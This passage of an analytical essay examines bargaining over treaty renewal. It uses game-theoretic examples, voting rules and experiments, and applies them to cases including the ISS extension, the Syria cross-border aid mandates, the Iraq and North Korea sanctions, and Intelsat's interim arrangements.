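The seat swaps protect both sides. If one country's capsule cannot fly, the other's can still carry the astronaut or cosmonaut needed to run the grounded country's half of the station. Bakanov called satellite coordination "a very reasonable request" from NASA, so if either side made a concession on that issue, it was Russia.

The technical exchange is the most likely American concession. Russia is building a new station with much less money than NASA has, and it might learn more from the exchange than it shares. But shared docking standards would also let an American capsule reach a Russian station in an emergency, and the two governments have published nothing that obliges NASA to hand over particular technology. Topky.sk's *Rusko a USA sa dohodli na prevádzkovaní vesmírnej stanice ISS*, citing the Russian news agency Interfax,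 reports that Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov saw prospects for cooperation on lunar programmes. He was describing Russia's hopes rather than an agreement with NASA.

The public record therefore shows no clear concession to Russia in return for its signature. NASA issued no statement of its own, so it may have made private promises. But Russia also had good reasons to accept 2030 without getting anything in return. The first module of its new station was not due until 2028, and two more years on the old one would reduce the risk of a gap. Holding back until 2026 was useful to Russia even if it won nothing from NASA, because Russia kept the right to leave in 2028 if its new station went better than expected.

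### The air leaks

NASA could have tried to use the extension as leverage too. Since at least 2021, air has been leaking through cracks in a tunnel between the Russian segment's Service Module and a docking port. In November 2021, the NASA Office of Inspector General recommended that NASA address the risk before agreeing to extend the station's life. NASA only partly accepted the recommendation, and Biden announced the extension to 2030 before the end of the year.

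The leaks worsened, reaching their highest rate yet in April 2024, and NASA gave them the highest possible score on its risk scale. The two agencies could keep the hatch to the tunnel closed, permanently if necessary, but they would then lose a cargo port and need more fuel to keep the station in position. They could not agree on what leak rate would be too high.

In March 2026 NASA told Congress that the leaks had stopped, but they soon returned. In June, five of the seven people on board took shelter in Crew Dragon while the other two prepared for extensive repairs. Roscosmos eventually decided to apply more sealant instead. When the two agencies announced the extension a month later, they still disagreed about how dangerous the leaks were.

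NASA might have obtained a stricter repair plan by refusing to continue until Russia accepted one. But that threat would have been hard to believe, because closing the station early would have left the United States without a station as well. Russia's threats over sanctions were hard to believe for the same reason. The extension kept the station going but gave neither partner a way to settle their most serious technical dispute.

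### What could change by 2030

The partners have not announced any extension beyond 2030. NASA hopes to move its work to privately owned stations before then, which it expects would save $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion a year. But the NASA Office of Inspector General warned in 2024 that the private stations might not be ready and that NASA might have to consider keeping the ISS longer. NASA would then need continued support from its partners, particularly Russia.

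The two countries could enter those talks in very different positions from the ones they held in 2026. Suppose two more years of the station are worth 10 to them together. Without the extension, each would get 2 if it had no replacement in orbit and 5 if it had one. Nash's rule then gives these results.

| Who has a replacement | United States gets | Russia gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
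| Russia only | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| United States only | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Both | 5, with or without the old station | 5, with or without the old station |

In July 2026 neither the United States nor Russia had a replacement station, and they continued on roughly the existing terms. If Russia launches its new station on time and the American companies are late, Russia could ask for much more in return for staying beyond 2030. It would not need to threaten to withdraw from the 1998 agreement, because it could let its approval run out. If both replacements are working, neither country will need the old station or have a reason to pay for an extension. However, a single Russian module would not fully replace the present station, and the station's age limits what anyone could gain by keeping it running. NASA planned to begin work in 2026 on an estimate of when the structure of the American half would no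 longer be safe.

Even with replacements in orbit, the partners would still have to bring down a structure weighing about 420 tonnes. The United States or Russia could disrupt this by withholding its equipment in the last months, and NASA's Inspector General thought a controlled descent was uncertain without a Russian commitment. But the station passes over both countries, and under Article 17 of the 1998 agreement both remain liable under international law for damage it causes on the ground. Russia would risk its own territory and money by refusing to help, so the threat is weaker than Rogozin suggested in 2022.

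## Renewal among several members: vetoes, majorities and exit

In an agreement between two members, a high lapse value (what a member would have if the agreement expired) strengthens that member's position, because the other cannot renew alone. With three or more members, the effect of a high lapse value depends on how many of them must consent to renewal. A member whose consent is required can demand large concessions for its vote, but if the others can outvote it, they may leave it out and renew with a member that asks for less.

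### One final offer, two voting rules

Suppose three members can renew an agreement worth 100 to them together. A lapse would give the first member 10, the second 20 and the third 50. The first member makes a single offer, and the agreement lapses if the vote on it fails.

If renewal requires unanimity, the first member must pay 20 to the second and 50 to the third, and keeps 30. If two votes are enough, it pays only the second member, whose vote costs less, and keeps 80. The third member's high lapse value therefore earns it 50 under unanimity but leaves it with nothing under majority rule.

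The first member does well here partly because only it can make an offer. If each member is equally likely to make the final offer, the average shares are as follows.

| Member | Lapse value | Average share under unanimity | Average share under majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Second | 20 | 26.7 | 36.7 |
| Third | 50 | 56.7 | 30 |

Under unanimity, each member gets what it would get if the treaty lapsed, plus a third of the 20 that renewal adds, much as Nash's rule divides the gain between two parties. Under majority rule, the third member gets 90 if it makes the offer and nothing otherwise, for an average of 30, well below the 50 it would get from a lapse.

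A majority can also renew an agreement that is worth less to the members as a group than a lapse. If the third member's lapse value were 80, the three would get 110 in total from a lapse and 100 from renewal. The agreement would end under unanimity, but under majority rule the first and second members could still renew it and leave the third worse off.

### Longer talks, and an experiment

Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, extend this reasoning to talks that may last several rounds. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division and all members vote. If the proposal fails, there is a fixed probability that the talks break down and each member gets its lapse value. Otherwise, the talks go to another round.

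Under unanimity, the average shares are the same as in the table above, however likely a breakdown is. Under any rule that requires fewer votes, the member with the highest lapse value never has the highest expected share if the members agree at once. The others rarely want its vote, so it gets little unless it makes the proposal itself. Miller and colleagues also show that a majority can approve terms that leave every member worse off than a breakdown would. A member may accept such terms because it fears that the next proposer will leave it out.

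An experiment tested the theory on 240 students at the University of the Basque Country. Groups of three divided 100 tokens, worth 30 euro cents each. After a failed vote, the game had a one in three chance of ending, in which case each player received a fallback payment that all three knew in advance. Half the students played under unanimity and half under majority rule. Everyone played ten games with each of three sets of fallbacks: 20, 20 and 20; 0, 20 and 40; and 0, 0 and 60. Each set totalled 60 tokens, so an agreement gave the group 40 more than it would get without one.

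| Fallbacks | Rule | Predicted average earnings | Actual average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | Unanimity | 13, 33, 53 | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 |
| 0, 20, 40 | Majority | 43, 34, 24 | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Unanimity | 13, 13, 73 | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Majority | 38, 38, 25 | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 |

The player with the largest fallback earned the most under unanimity, as the theory predicts. Under majority rule, proposers tended to exclude that player. When the other two players had different fallbacks, 57 per cent of proposals paid only the one with the smaller fallback, and this rose to 71 per cent in the last ten games. The player with the largest fallback earned less than the others by a statistically significant amount only when the fallbacks were 0, 0 and 60. When they were 0, 20 and 40, all three players earned about the same.

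The theory failed more clearly on delay. It predicts that the first proposal always passes, but 77 to 79 per cent of first proposals passed under majority rule. Under unanimity, 46 per cent passed when the fallbacks were equal and 30 per cent when they were 0, 20 and 40. The theory also predicts that, with equal fallbacks, a proposer will offer a partner the same amount under either rule, but proposers offered partners an average of 34.6 tokens under majority rule and 30.4 under unanimity.

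One possible reason for the delays is that players under unanimity had less to lose by making a greedy offer or rejecting a reasonable one. With equal fallbacks, an even three-way split gave each player only about 7 tokens more than the value of continuing after a failed vote. Under majority rule, an even split between two players gave each of them about 22 tokens more than continuing.

The players with a fallback of 60 did surprisingly badly under unanimity. Others offered them an average of 51 tokens, and they ended up with 58.7, slightly less than they could have secured by voting no every time. Other players were apparently reluctant to give them so much more than an equal share, and some of the high-fallback players accepted less. In Anbarci and Feltovich's two-player experiments, offers also varied less with fallbacks than theory predicts. A government with a strong fallback may likewise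 get less than its position seems to justify, especially if its partners think the terms are unfair.

Miller and colleagues suggest that unanimity encourages members to act tough, because a partner that believes them has to offer more. Under majority rule, the same act could get them excluded. They also describe a 2010 model by the economist Bård Harstad that applies a similar argument to the choice of representatives. When a project needs a large majority, voters tend to send someone who likes the status quo and can demand a better deal. They tend to send an enthusiast when a small majority is enough, because others are more likely to include that person.

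### An outvoted member can leave

A state normally takes on new treaty obligations only if it consents. When an agreement's term ends, some members may therefore renew it among themselves, but an outvoted member need not stay. The founders can agree otherwise in advance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, let a majority of its parties extend it for all of them, although each kept a right to withdraw.

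In the three-member example, the third member would reject a share of zero if it could get 50 by leaving. Whether the others would pay it to stay depends on what the agreement is worth without that member. Suppose the first two members could run a smaller version worth 40. The first would keep 20 after paying the second member 20, but it could keep 30 by paying both partners to stay. It would therefore pay the third member 50, even though it did not need that member's vote. If the smaller version were worth 70, the first member would keep 50 after paying the second, so it would let the third leave.

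The right to leave therefore gives the third member leverage only if its departure would reduce the agreement's value by more than the 50 the others would have to pay to keep it. With a veto over renewal, even a member that contributed very little could demand 50 for its consent, provided the others could not continue without it.

If one member blocks renewal, the others may be able to let the old treaty lapse and sign a new one without it. A veto gives the most leverage when they cannot do this, perhaps because the old agreement controls a building or a legal power that they cannot recreate.

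A member that leaves while the others continue may also do better or worse than it would if the agreement lapsed for everyone. A country that leaves a fishing agreement can benefit from the catch limits the others still observe, so it might prefer leaving by itself to a complete lapse. A country that leaves a customs union has to pay the tariffs the others still charge outsiders, so it might prefer the union to end for everyone.

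### Acting without the Security Council

Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution by voting against it, but a powerful state may be able to act without the Council's approval. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, models bargaining between a superpower that can act outside the Council, alone or with an ally, and other states that hold vetoes. In the model, being able to act outside the Council helps the superpower obtain agreements that the others would otherwise veto, although usually not on the terms it likes best.

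Suppose, for example, that the Council is deciding how severely to act against a government, on a scale from 0 to 10. The superpower wants 8. Another permanent member wants 0, which is what happens if nobody acts, so it would normally veto any action. Now suppose the superpower can act alone at 8, but doing so is as bad for it as an outcome three points from its ideal. It would then accept any resolution at 5 or above. The other member would accept anything below 8, because the superpower would respond to a veto by acting alone at 8. Both therefore prefer a resolution at 6 to unilateral action.

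The agreement depends on the other member believing the threat. If that member thinks the superpower is bluffing, it vetoes the resolution at 6. The superpower then acts alone, which is more burdensome for it and produces a worse result for the member that vetoed. Voeten finds that uncertainty about the outside option can, under some conditions, lead to unilateral action that everyone would rather have avoided.

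In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia without a UN Security Council resolution because its members expected Russia to veto one. Russia's veto could deny the campaign legal authority but not prevent it. A veto over a UN aid operation is stronger, because UN agencies may refuse to work without authorisation and other states may be unable to replace them.

### Cross-border aid to Syria

In July 2014 the UN Security Council authorised UN agencies to deliver aid to opposition-held parts of Syria through four border crossings without the Syrian government's consent. If this mandate lapsed, the agencies would need the government's permission. Syria's ally Russia, along with China, argued that crossing the border without consent undermined Syria's sovereignty. They wanted aid to travel through government-held territory instead.

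A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against it from a permanent member, though a permanent member can abstain without blocking it. A permanent member therefore bargains much as it would under unanimity. The ten elected members bargain under conditions closer to majority rule, since a draft can pass without any particular one of them.

| Date | Resolution | Crossings | Months granted | Vetoes before the decision |
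|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 2165 | 4 | About 6 | None |
| December 2014 | 2191 | 4 | 12 | None |
| December 2015 | 2258 | 4 | 12 | None |
| December 2016 | 2332 | 4 | 12 | None |
| December 2017 | 2393 | 4 | 12 | None |
| December 2018 | 2449 | 4 | 12 | None |
| January 2020 | 2504 | 2 | 6 | One, in December 2019 |
| July 2020 | 2533 | 1 | 12 | Two |
| July 2021 | 2585 | 1 | 6, and 6 more after a report | None |
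| July 2022 | 2642 | 1 | 6 | One |
| January 2023 | 2672 | 1 | 6 | None |
| July 2023 | None | Mandate lapsed | – | One |

Russia abstained in 2017 and 2018 but did not get fewer crossings or a shorter mandate. It first won large concessions after it and China vetoed a renewal in December 2019. The next month, the Council dropped the crossings from Jordan and Iraq and halved the mandate's length. Losing the Jordanian crossing mattered little because the Syrian army had retaken the area behind it in 2018.

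In July 2020 China and Russia vetoed a draft that would have kept both remaining crossings open, according to The National's *UN Security Council renews Syria cross-border aid for another six months* (2023). Four drafts failed that week before the Council agreed on a single crossing, Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border, according to Security Council Report's *August 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). The UN had used the other crossing, Bab al-Salam, to supply northern Aleppo. Giving it up meant that convoys had to travel further and cross front lines, on roads that were often congested and sometimes closed, the United Nations (2020) told the Council in a report.

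The 2021 resolution renewed the mandate for six months, and for another six "subject to" a report by the Secretary-General on the operation's transparency and on aid through government-held areas. Security Council Report's *Syria* (2021) notes that the vote was unanimous. The wording let Russia point to a six-month limit and a new reporting requirement, while the other members got a year's mandate without a second vote.

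A year later Russia vetoed a twelve-month extension, and the mandate lapsed for two days before the Council agreed on six months. This time a further six months required a new resolution, as Global Issues' *Syria* (2022) reports. That gave Russia another expiry at which to make demands. France, the United Kingdom and the United States abstained because of the shorter term, according to Mugtama's *UN Security Council agrees to extend Syria cross-border aid for 6 months*.

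But when that expiry came in January 2023, Russia voted for another six months without winning a further cut. Its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, called the vote a "difficult decision" and complained that the aid was going to an area full of terrorists (UN News' *Security Council unanimously agrees to extend Syria cross-border aid lifeline* (2023)).

Up to this point, Russia acted like member A in the first section's example, in the case where lapse was worth 5 to A. It rejected the terms on offer but accepted better ones. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) says that keeping Bab al-Hawa open seemed to suit both Russia and Syria. But Russia could not dictate the terms because its own drafts needed nine votes, so the eventual resolutions fell between its demands and those of the Western members.

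### Why the mandate lapsed in July 2023

The mandate was due to expire on 10 July. Switzerland and Brazil, which drafted the resolution, proposed renewing it for twelve months. The United Kingdom and the United States also wanted two more crossings. Russia offered six months at Bab al-Hawa and asked for a UN report on how sanctions affected Syria's humanitarian needs.

The elected members then agreed on a compromise of nine months. The United Arab Emirates relayed a counter-proposal from Russia and Syria for six months, with three more if Syria consented in writing. The two sides now disagreed more about consent than about duration. By accepting the consent requirement, the Council would have conceded that aid needed the Syrian government's permission, at least for the last three months. The drafters left the requirement out because they thought most members would reject it.

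On 11 July thirteen members voted for the nine-month draft and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. Nebenzya then said that if the Russian draft also failed, the mechanism "can as well shut down". That draft got two votes. Security Council Report notes that earlier Russian vetoes had usually led to new drafts and an eventual deal. This time Russia did not seem willing to continue negotiating, although Switzerland and Brazil still were.

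Russia's fallback had improved since January, when a lapse would have closed the UN's only crossing from Turkey. After an earthquake in February, the Syrian government opened two other crossings from Turkey to UN aid, and in May it extended this permission for three months. Russia could therefore end the mandate in July without cutting off all UN aid from Turkey.

The timing supports this explanation, because July was the first expiry after those crossings opened. But Russia's relations with the West had also worsened over the war in Ukraine. Six days after the vote, Russia left the agreement allowing Ukraine to export grain through the Black Sea, which suggests it may have become less willing to cooperate on other matters too.

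### What followed the lapse

On 13 July Syria gave the UN permission to use Bab al-Hawa for six months. It required the UN to avoid contact with groups that Syria considered terrorist, and wanted the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent to supervise distribution. The UN's humanitarian office replied that its staff had to be able to talk to whoever controlled an area, and that neither organisation was present in north-west Syria. UN convoys did not use the crossing again until September.

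The Western members could have had six months of access through the same crossing, under the Council's authority, by accepting Russia's draft. They may have expected another round of talks, as in earlier years. Instead, the mandate expired, and the UN's system for monitoring the convoys ended with it. France said the lapse had also ended the UN's mandate for early recovery work, such as repairing basic services.

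The lapse made UN aid depend on Syrian consent, an outcome Russia had not won in nine years of renewals. Syria, rather than the Council, could now refuse an extension. China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates welcomed Syria's permission and treated further deliveries as a matter between Syria and the UN. Security Council Report adds that Russia thought the Council's reporting requirements had also ended, while some other members thought they still applied.

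### A veto that keeps old terms in force

The sanctions that the Security Council imposed on Iraq after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 had no end date. Lifting them required a new resolution, which the United States or the United Kingdom could veto. The international lawyer David Caron called this power to block the end of a measure the "reverse veto". By the mid-1990s France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions, but they had to persuade the governments that wanted to keep them.

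The Security Council's sanctions on Iraq had no end date, so they stayed in force unless the Council agreed to change them, and the United States and Britain could keep them by vetoing every change. Under a renewable mandate, the two countries would have needed French and Russian consent at every expiry, and might have had to offer concessions to get it. The sanctions lasted until May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed Iraq's government.

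Governments that opposed the sanctions could still weaken them by enforcing them less strictly, and by 2000 several had resumed flights to Baghdad. Like an outvoted member that leaves an agreement, they could not end the sanctions, but they had leverage because they could reduce the sanctions' value to the governments that wanted to continue them.

The Council has also combined the two arrangements in its sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, and the panel closed the following month. The sanctions stayed in force because Russia would have needed a new resolution to lift them.

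## Deadlines, short extensions and old terms that continue: the Intelsat case

The Security Council set an end date for the panel monitoring the North Korea sanctions, but not for the sanctions. A treaty's founders make similar choices when they decide how long the treaty or an extension lasts, and whether the old terms continue while the members negotiate. These choices affect which member can wait without losing much.

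### Why agreement comes late

Negotiators often settle just before a deadline. In a sample of court cases that Williams studied in 1983, 70 per cent settled in the last thirty days before the trial, and 13 per cent on the day itself. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker found the same pattern in bargaining experiments they published in 1988. It persisted when they changed the bargaining conditions, although other results changed. The 2021 extension of New START also came shortly before the treaty was due to expire.

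*Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines* attributes the delay to optimism about bargaining power. Suppose two members have 100 to divide and get nothing if time runs out. Whoever makes the last offer can take almost everything. If each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of making that offer, each expects about 80 from waiting, so no early split can satisfy both. At the last moment, one of them gets to make the final offer and the other has to accept it.

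In the same model, the delay disappears if the deadline is random and the members can exchange offers very quickly. Nobody then knows which offer will be the last, so a member that receives a harsh offer can usually reply in time. A treaty could end on a randomly drawn date, but its members would find it hard to plan budgets and staffing around it.

Leaving negotiations late is risky when the members disagree about what is fair. At Bilkent University in Turkey, 360 students took a general knowledge quiz and then bargained in pairs over a salary budget. They knew which of the two had done better, and that the better performer had received two-thirds of the budget in the past. Each pair could follow that precedent or split the money equally, but got nothing from the bargaining if it failed to agree. The share of pairs that failed was 4.5 per cent with ten minutes to bargain, 31.4 per cent with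 90 seconds and 38.1 per cent with 45 seconds. Even the most hurried pairs exchanged several offers, so a lack of time to type does not fully explain the failures. Time pressure did the most harm when the first proposals were far apart.

Experienced negotiators may cope better with deadlines. Sutter, Kocher and Strauss found in 2003 that people under time pressure rejected about 60 per cent of take-it-or-leave-it offers, compared with 20 per cent without it, but the difference vanished once they had played the game repeatedly. Governments that renew a treaty only every five or ten years get less practice with it.

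In bargaining models where one side hides what it would accept, a worse fallback leads to more agreements, and a larger share of them come right at the deadline. Members that soften the consequences of missing a deadline should therefore expect to miss it more often.

### Short extensions and changing lapse values

Members that run out of time can agree on a short extension. This saves the agreement but soon brings back the threat of lapse, as the six-month mandates for aid to Syria did. A short extension does not necessarily improve the terms for the member that threatens to leave. Suppose C and D share 100 a year under an agreement, and would get 10 and 30 a year respectively if it lapsed. Under Nash's rule, D gets 60 a year whether they renew once for five years or five times for one year.

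The length of the extension matters if lapse values change. Suppose D is learning to manage alone, so its lapse value rises by 4 each year. If the members renew annually, D's share rises from 60 in the first year to 68 in the fifth, for a five-year total of 320. A five-year renewal at 60 would bring D 300. D therefore gains from short terms, while C gains if it can fix the first year's terms for all five.

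If D foresees this, it can ask for 64 a year in return for a five-year commitment, which also adds up to 320. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) argues more generally that a state that expects to grow stronger gives something up when it joins an agreement that is costly to leave. Such a state will therefore often ask for a larger share of the benefits or an easier exit, such as a withdrawal clause or an end date. The article also uses this reasoning to explain why weak agreements often become more constraining later.

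C may prefer annual renewals if it doubts that D will grow stronger, because giving D 64 from the start would compensate it for strength it might never gain. C may also prefer them if it cares most about the early years, because it keeps 40 in the first year, compared with 36 under the five-year deal, though only 32 in the fifth.

If founders expect one member to grow stronger, they already know who is likely to ask for more when the term ends. But if they choose a limited term because none of them yet knows who will gain, any member might turn out to have leverage. Koremenos, in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, finds this kind of uncertainty among the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

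Frequent renewals also give the agreement more chances to fail. If each renewal has a 5 per cent chance of failing, an agreement renewed every year has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years, compared with about 90 per cent for one renewed every five years. The difference would be smaller if short renewals were easier to agree, as Fearon's model suggests they can be. But members may still hesitate to pay for equipment that takes ten years to recover its cost when the agreement could end next year.

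### When the old terms continue

When the old terms continue by default, no member can use the threat of lapse as leverage. Suppose the old terms are at 6 on the earlier 0-to-10 scale of treaty strictness, and a member whose ideal is 1 makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a partner whose ideal is 8. If the treaty would otherwise lapse to 0, the partner accepts 1, as in the earlier example. If the old terms continue, the partner can keep 6 by saying no, so it rejects anything lower.

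| Proposer's ideal | Acceptor's ideal | Outcome if the treaty would lapse to 0 | Outcome if the old terms of 6 would continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

When the old terms lie between the two members' ideals, they stay in force whoever makes the offer, because the members change them only if both want to move in the same direction. The continuation default therefore shifts the leverage to the member that is fairly content with the old terms, here the one whose ideal is 8.

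Founders could also choose a fallback in between, such as limits that fall from 6 to 4 if the members miss the renewal date. The outcome in the first row would then be 4, because any fallback between 1 and 8 becomes the outcome for these two members when the one at 1 makes the offer.

This reasoning assumes that the old terms are worth as much as before. A dissatisfied member may be able to reduce their value by withdrawing, or by doing only what they require. If the contented member wants something the old terms do not provide, such as money for expansion, it has to bargain for it.

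### Intelsat's interim terms

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own and run a single worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States took part through COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created two years earlier. The US government wanted a quick success in the space race and wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building its own system, which would serve mainly rich countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States obtained favourable interim terms quickly by promising to negotiate permanent ones later.

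The interim agreement had a target date but no expiry date. Its text appears in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Under Article IX, a committee of the members had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The members would then try to bring a permanent agreement into force by 1 January 1970. If they missed that date, Article XV kept the interim agreement in effect until a permanent one replaced it.

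Each member's votes on the committee matched its share of the investment, which the founders had based on forecasts of telephone traffic. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 per cent, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because later members could take up to 17 per cent of the total, which would have reduced a 60.1 per cent share to 49.9 per cent. The original share was therefore probably nearer 61 per cent.

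For fourteen kinds of important decision, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. Since the United States held more than half the votes, the others could never reach that total without it. The United States also needed some European support, because Canada, Japan and Australia together held only 8.5 per cent. But if the committee had not settled certain early decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches within sixty days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points, which the United States could reach with those three countries alone.

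The interim agreement also made COMSAT the manager of the whole system. If the United States was content with these terms, the strictness example suggests it could have kept them by rejecting every proposed change.

### What the United States gave up

| Subject | Interim terms | Permanent terms |
|---|---|---|
| American vote | About 61 per cent at first, at least 50.5 per cent | At most 40 per cent |
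| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Possible, through a set procedure |
| Body with one vote per country | None | An assembly of all member states |

The United States made its first offer in October 1967, more than a year before the committee's report was due. The proposal, which appears in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, would have capped any member's vote at 50 per cent and required two-thirds of the votes for all substantive decisions. The United States would have lost little voting power, because a member with half the votes can block a two-thirds majority. The proposal would also have let countries set up separate satellites for their domestic traffic, under certain conditions, and kept a single manager with functions similar to COMSAT's.

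The conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969, and the American government wanted it to finish by 21 March. Sixteen European governments objected to the deadline, arguing that a satisfactory and lasting agreement needed proper discussion and that the interim arrangements should continue until the members agreed on new ones. The document index of the *Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (1969) records a recess until 18 November. According to Forethought, a preparatory committee worked on the proposals during 1969, and the second conference did not open until February 1970.

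Japan and Australia then proposed a compromise, and a working group spent the rest of 1970 turning it into a draft. The members agreed on the text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date. Intelsat, which had reached every continent by 1969, kept operating in the meantime, so neither the Americans nor the Europeans had to settle quickly to keep the service. If the old terms had lapsed, the delay would have left the members without an agreement.

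### Why Washington conceded

The talks took place because of a promise made in 1964. Under Article IX, the United States had to call the conference, and the permanent arrangements had to give every member a chance to help decide general policy. Breaking that promise would have been awkward for the United States, which had set up Intelsat partly to win goodwill abroad.

But the promise did not require the United States to accept a 40 per cent cap or remove COMSAT as manager. Under Article IX, the committee even had to consider making the interim arrangements permanent. Washington could have claimed that its 1967 offer honoured the promise, so something else must explain why it went beyond that offer.

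The promise also protected some American aims, because the permanent agreement had to follow the principles of the 1964 preamble. The permanent agreement's own preamble, in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), repeats the principle that satellite communications should be available to all nations without discrimination.

A second possible explanation is the conference's voting rule. The United States wanted the conference to adopt texts by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. The European governments preferred to avoid formal votes on substance, at least in the early rounds. Intelsat had 68 members by March 1969. If all of them attended with one vote each, blocking a text would have taken 23 votes. The sixteen European governments could not have done so alone, and neither could the United States, so Washington had proposed a rule that weakened its own veto as well as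 Europe's.

According to Forethought, delegates at the final conference in 1971 needed a two-thirds majority to amend the unresolved parts of the text, so the United States could have lost a vote on a particular clause. But it could still have refused to join the new organisation, which would then have lacked its largest investor and the American rockets that launched its satellites. The voting rule therefore does not explain why the United States accepted the agreement as a whole.

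An American briefing paper from November 1968 noted that a vote might not settle the matter, because the interim agreement did not explain how a new one would replace it. A member that had objected throughout could therefore claim not to be bound. The paper recommended meeting objections, seeking large majorities and offering reasonable terms to buy out any member that stayed outside. The interim terms would continue until a new agreement replaced them, which protected the American position but also let a dissatisfied European government hold out for better terms without losing its satellite service.

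Europe's growing ability to build its own satellites offers a third explanation. Article XV preserved American votes but did not stop other countries from leaving, which any member could do on three months' notice. If costs exceeded the founders' estimate of $200 million, members could decline to contribute more, and others could take over their share. By July 1968 Intelsat's contracts came to about $153 million.

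In 1964 the European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. Their companies then gained experience through Intelsat contracts. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* gives the value of the work awarded to companies outside the United States.

| Satellite programme | Work outside the United States | Share of the contract |
|---|---|---|
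| Intelsat II | $0.3 million | 0.9 per cent |
| Intelsat III | $2.2 million | about 6.5 per cent |
| Intelsat IV | $19.4 million | 35 per cent |

The increase overstates what European companies could have done alone. On Intelsat IV, they were subcontractors to the American company Hughes. American officials admitted that Intelsat had bent its rule of buying the best equipment at the best price, and estimated that European participation added $4.4 million to the cost of Intelsat IV. Even so, they took the possibility of separate systems seriously. One paper recommended helping foreign industries develop their technology, partly to reduce the pressure for "undesirable separate systems". France was already arguing that countries should be able to own particular satellites separately, to protect their industries.

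Europe's threat to leave Intelsat was likely to carry more weight in later years than in 1969. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade, and regional systems began to compete with it only in the 1980s. Leaving in 1969 would probably have harmed the European countries more than the United States. But the permanent agreement had to hold the members together for many years, and the founders had expected the American lead to shrink. If European governments still expected this in 1969, they had reason to think they would gain by waiting. That would also explain why they resisted the March deadline, although the reasons they gave were the complexity of the agreement and the protection of their investments.

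By then, the United States had less need of the interim terms. It had wanted early control mainly to choose the type of satellite, and it had secured high-orbit satellites that stay above the same place on Earth. These needed simpler ground stations, which made the system more suitable for poorer countries. Like C in the example of annual renewals, the United States had accepted a smaller share later in return for a larger one at the start.

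The promise best explains why the United States negotiated, and Europe's prospects probably explain much of what it conceded beyond the 1967 offer. The evidence for the second point is indirect, because the briefing papers predate the United States' acceptance of the 40 per cent cap. American negotiating instructions from 1970 and 1971 would be better evidence. If they show that officials offered votes in return for limits on separate systems, the fear of European competition mattered. If officials were willing to reduce the American vote without asking for such limits, the promise or the wish for goodwill probably mattered more.

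### Devices that shift leverage

Founders can change later bargaining by changing what each member gets if talks fail. In the earlier example, renewal is worth 10 to A and B together, and the old terms give A 4 and B 6. If letting the agreement lapse is worth 5 to A and 2 to B, Nash's rule gives A 6.5. The table uses invented values to show how four devices would change that share.

| Device | A's fallback | B's fallback | A's share after renewal |
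|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| The old terms continue | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| An early decision date gives B time to prepare | 5 | 3.5 | 5.75 |
| Each member forfeits 1 if the agreement lapses | 4 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Equipment worth 2 goes to B instead of A | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |

A continuation default protects B completely here because A can no longer use a lapse to improve its terms. But it also gives B little reason to negotiate, even if the terms have become outdated or unfair. Oregon's school districts had this problem when their permitted levy stayed the same while prices rose. Founders could let the old terms continue for only a year or two, which would give nearly finished talks time to succeed. However, that would also postpone the real deadline, and the members might wait for the new one.

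An early decision date requires members to say, perhaps two years before the agreement ends, whether they will renew. B can use those two years to find a replacement, so it loses less if A leaves. The members also have time for another round of talks if the first fails. But they have to decide with less experience of how the agreement works, which is a serious drawback if they chose a limited term to learn. Missing the date also needs to have a consequence, such as treating silence as a refusal. Intelsat's members missed their target of January 1970 by three years because nothing happened when it passed.

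If each member deposits money and loses it when the agreement lapses, both have more reason to renew. Equal penalties reduce both fallbacks by the same amount, so they do not change the split in the table. They do widen the bargaining range, which makes an accidental lapse less likely. They can also lead members to renew an agreement they would be better off ending. If A's lapse value were 9 and B's 2, the two would do better apart, but a penalty of 1 each would lead them to renew. Nash's rule would then give A 8.5 and B 1.5, leaving each half a unit worse off than if the agreement had lapsed without a penalty. A penalty on A alone would lower A's share, but the founders would need to know in advance which member was likely to threaten a lapse, or agree later on who was to blame for one.

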